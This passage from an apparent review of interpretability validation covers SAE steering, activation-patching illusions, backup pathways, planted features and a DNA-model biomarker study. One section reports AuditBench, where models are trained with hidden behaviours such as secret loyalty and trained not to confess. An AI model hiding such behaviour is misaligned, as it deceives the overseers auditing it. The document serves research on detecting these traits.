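The correlation was 0.54 among SAEs with about 50 active features per token, but slightly negative among those with 520 or 820. Each sparsity level had only 15 SAEs, so this trend is uncertain.

The correlation vanished when Wang and colleagues kept only influential features, but they compared interpretability with the *percentage* by which selection improved an SAE's steering score. An SAE that starts with a low score can improve by a large percentage and still steer badly. The result therefore doesn't show that interpretability is irrelevant to how well the selected features steer.

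Steering scores were low, averaging 0.13 to 0.17 out of 2 before selection and 0.29 to 0.40 after it. They also depend on human concepts, because the judge looked for a named concept and would give no credit to a feature with a strong, consistent effect that nobody could describe.

### Effects that the network doesn't normally produce

An intervention can succeed by making the network do something it never does on ordinary inputs. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) studied activation patching, in which researchers copy the network's activity on one input into its run on another, as in the earlier test with prompts about years. Researchers can patch a whole layer or a single direction within it, often one found by searching for the largest effect on the answer.

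Makelov and colleagues show how this can mislead with a network that takes a number x and returns it unchanged. It has three hidden units:

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

output = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

Only h₃ carries the number to the output. Suppose the input is 1, so the hidden units are (1, 0, 1). A researcher takes activity from the input 5, where the hidden units are (5, 0, 5), and patches it in only along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂. This adds 2 to both h₁ and h₂ and gives (3, 2, 1), so the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

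The patch has exactly the same effect as copying h₃, even though h₁ has no influence on the output and h₂ is zero for every real input. The patch uses the variation in h₁ to activate a pathway through h₂ that is normally inactive.

They then looked for this effect in GPT-2 Small, which can work out who receives something in a sentence. If Mary and John go shopping and John hands over some milk, the model predicts that he gives it to Mary. They searched for a direction that encoded the order of the names. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. A reduction of more than 100% means that the model preferred the wrong name on average. The "main stream" is the running total to which each layer adds its output.

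| What they patched | Reduction in preference | Answers that switched |
|---|---|---|
| A whole layer | −8% | 0% |
| The best direction in that layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction, without the part that cannot affect the layer's output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The best direction in the main stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

One direction in the layer had a large effect, but patching the whole layer made the model slightly *more* confident of the right name, so the layer probably wasn't passing on the order of the names. The direction in the main stream is more convincing because it had nearly the same effect (127.5%) after a similar removal.

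In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) consider the GPT-2 evidence weak because switching 4.2% of the answers looks to them like a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues defend their measure by arguing that several parts of a network often contribute to one answer, so a single part can matter without switching the answer.

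Wu and colleagues also object to the test that removes the part of a direction that cannot affect the output. In the three-unit network, they applied it to h₃, the direction that carries the number, and got an output of 1.8 instead of 5. By their method, the misleading direction gives 2.6, which is closer to 5, so it looks more genuine than h₃. Scaling the remaining part of each direction back to full length makes both give 5. Either way, the test can't show which direction is genuine in this network.

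They also reject the word "illusion", because a direction that changes the output reveals a real fact about the network. That is reasonable if the claim is about what the network can do. But a description of a feature is usually a claim about what the network does on ordinary inputs, and an effect produced through a dormant pathway is not evidence for that. Two useful safeguards are comparing a direction with its whole layer and checking whether the patched activity ever occurs naturally. The three-unit network would fail the second check, because h₂ is never 2 without patching.

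### Backup pathways

Interventions can also miss a unit that matters. Makelov and colleagues and Méloux and colleagues both cite evidence that other parts of a language model can compensate when researchers remove one. In the tiny network described earlier, for example, either of two nodes can turn the output on. Deleting either node alone changes nothing, so someone who tested them separately would conclude that neither matters. Deleting both would reveal the mistake, but a layer of 512 neurons has 130,816 pairs to test, and a backup may involve more than two neurons.

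If deleting a unit has no effect, that is weak evidence that the unit has no role, because a backup may replace the missing signal. Turning the unit on can still show its role, since the backup may be unable to cancel an extra signal.

Even so, interventions are among the better ways to find structure that a judge would miss. Researchers can measure the effect of every unit before naming any of them, then investigate the most influential ones even if their examples look meaningless.

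### Features planted in artificial data

An experimenter who builds the data knows which features it contains. Korznikov and colleagues chose 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made artificial activations by adding up about 20 at a time. They then trained four types of SAE, each with the correct number of features and the correct sparsity.

When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four types accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations. But three of them recovered only 7–9% of the planted features, and nearly all of those were very common. The fourth, TopK, which limits each input to a fixed number of active features, recovered 43%. When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% and the others almost none.

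In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) tested 200 SAEs on planted features, some of which occurred only together with others. The SAEs reconstructed their inputs almost perfectly, but none recovered the full set of features. The typical learned direction had a cosine similarity of 0.5–0.7 to the closest true feature, well below the required 0.95. These tests covered 10 of the 165 planned combinations of settings.

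Real activations may be easier to separate into features than Korznikov and colleagues' artificial ones. Their artificial data had 20 active features in 100 dimensions, while their SAEs for a real language model had 80 to 320 in 2,304 dimensions, a lower ratio. But artificial data usually satisfies the SAE assumption that activations are sums of a few directions, and real activations might not.

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a larger benchmark in which features are correlated and some are special cases of others. SAEs show several of the same weaknesses on it as on language models, which is some reason to think its results carry over.

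Researchers can also use planted features to check measures of SAE quality. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), Chanin compared standard measures with the true quality of SAEs trained on the benchmark. One measure, which uses features to remove misleading correlations, gave lower scores to better SAEs at some settings. Chanin couldn't test automated interpretability scores, because they require features with a verbal meaning and the planted ones are random directions. The benchmark can therefore show whether an SAE found a feature, but not whether a judge would describe it correctly.

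### Behaviours planted in language models

Other researchers train a language model to have a hidden behaviour, then see whether an investigator can discover it. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 such models, each with one of 14 behaviours, including flattery and secret loyalty to a country. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI agent questioned each model, used one additional tool and made ten guesses. It succeeded if any guess was right.

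The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with conversation alone and 58.0% of the time with the best tool. That tool had another model write many varied openings for the target to continue, and it did not examine the target's internals. SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model.

How much other internal tools helped depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. For one group of models trained on documents describing the behaviour, the average success rate was 46.9% with five internal tools and 40.2% without them. For models trained on example conversations, the tools made almost no difference.

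One reason may be that narrow training leaves unusually obvious traces. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found such traces in 33 models, even when the models processed unrelated text. The paper describes them as "artificially strong" compared with those that ordinary, more varied training would leave.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They gave each small language model one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They trained in each quirk in several ways and adjusted the training so that the resulting models showed it about equally often.

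Four interpretability methods still found the quirk much more easily in some models than in others. Quirks were often harder to find when the researchers had mixed them into a model's normal training data. They were generally much harder to find in models that had learned them by imitating another model's answers. Szablewski and colleagues left SAEs out of the main results because they found that SAEs gave little valid signal.

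Success with one planted behaviour shows that a method can find that kind of trace, but gives a poor estimate of how often it would find a problem that arose naturally. The researchers also know that a model mentions submarines, but not which units make it do so. They therefore can't check an investigator's account of the mechanism, which could be wrong even if the investigator has identified the behaviour.

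### Predictions about patients and proteins

Interpretability can also suggest new hypotheses about the world that other scientists can test. In 2026, Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* described work with the company Prima Mente on Pleiades, a model with 7 billion weights trained on human DNA and its chemical marks. Researchers had used Pleiades to detect Alzheimer's disease from fragments of DNA in blood.

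Goodfire trained an SAE on the model and estimated how much each feature contributed to the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the performance, and all nine were strongly correlated with the length of the DNA fragments. The researchers had expected chemical marks called methylation to matter most.

They then built a much simpler classifier that used only fragment lengths, trained it on 81 people and tested it on 25 people from a separate group. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a classifier gives a random patient a higher score than a random healthy person, which is 0.5 for guessing.

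| Information used | AUROC on the 25 people | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Estimated cell types | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All of these | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

Fragment length did better than guessing, but the test was too small to show that it is more useful than the alternatives. Goodfire's *Life Sciences* page nevertheless calls the result "the first major finding in the natural sciences" to come from reverse-engineering such a model, but Goodfire's research report includes the caveat that fragment length might reflect how the data were collected rather than the disease.

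The work claims both that fragment length helps to detect Alzheimer's and that Pleiades relies on fragment length. The simple classifier is evidence only for the first claim. If fragment length differs between patients and healthy people, the classifier would work just as well whether or not Pleiades used length.

The claim about Pleiades could also be true even if the claim about the disease were false. For instance, if laboratories had stored patients' blood for longer and the DNA had broken up, Pleiades might have learned to detect the storage time. The trade publication GEN reported that Pleiades detected early Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease with 89% success, but that figure doesn't show how it did so.

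Each claim needs its own test. Researchers could test the claim about the disease on more patients from different hospitals. To test the claim about Pleiades, they could predict how the diagnosis should change with the fragment lengths in its input, then change those lengths while keeping everything else as similar as possible.

Using a feature to design proteins would raise the same issue. Suppose researchers amplify a feature they label "heat stability", have a model generate 50 proteins, and find in the laboratory that these survive higher temperatures than 50 proteins made by amplifying random directions. This would be good evidence that amplifying the feature produces heat-stable proteins. But the model might not use the feature when it processes natural proteins, since strong amplification could activate a dormant pathway.

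### The checks compared

The table also includes randomised controls, database matching and teaching tests.

| Check | Does it need a human concept? | Does it catch false patterns? | Does it catch missed structure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact mechanism | It needs suitable mathematics, but no familiar category | Yes, if formulas replace the real activity | Yes, the remaining error shows how much is missing |
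| Intervention with a written prediction | Only to state the prediction | Usually, but a dormant pathway can pass | Partly, though backups can hide a unit |
| Features planted in artificial data | No | Yes, for that data | Yes, for that data |
| Behaviours planted in a language model | Yes, to describe the behaviour | Yes, for false claims about the behaviour | Only if it is the planted behaviour |
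| Laboratory or clinical test | Yes, to choose what to measure | Only false claims about the world | Rarely |
| Randomised control | No more than the score it accompanies | Yes, if they also appear without training | No |
| Database matching | Yes | Yes, where the database is complete | Only if the database lists it |
| Teaching test | No name is necessary | Yes, if the test cases are varied | Yes, if people can learn it |
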